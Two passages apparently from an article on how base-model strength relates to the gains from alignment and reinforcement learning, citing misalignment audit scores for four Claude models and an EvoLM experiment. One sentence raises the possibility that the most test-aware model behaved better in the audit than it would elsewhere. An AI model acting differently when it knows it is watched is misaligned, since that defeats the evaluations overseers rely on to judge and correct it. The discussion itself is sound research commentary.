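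One of Anthropic's charts compares four Claude models that have different bases but were post-trained at about the same time, rather than successive releases on one base. Anthropic scored them for misaligned behavior in an automated audit, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base, scored 2.67. Kaplan takes this as a sign that stronger bases learn more general lessons from alignment training, and he worries that a limit on loss would push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning on weaker bases. He admits that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

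A more direct test of the two positions would apply one reinforcement learning recipe to several bases with different losses. If the recipe added about the same number of points to each, that would suggest later training is a largely separate source of capability. If it added much more to the better bases, that would support Pachocki's account, because the gains would depend on what pretraining had supplied. EvoLM ran a similar experiment on very small models and found gains of 4 to 6 points in mathematics on every base, with no clear tendency for the better ones to gain more. OpenAI and Anthropic could run the same experiment on models hundreds of times larger, and may well have done so already.
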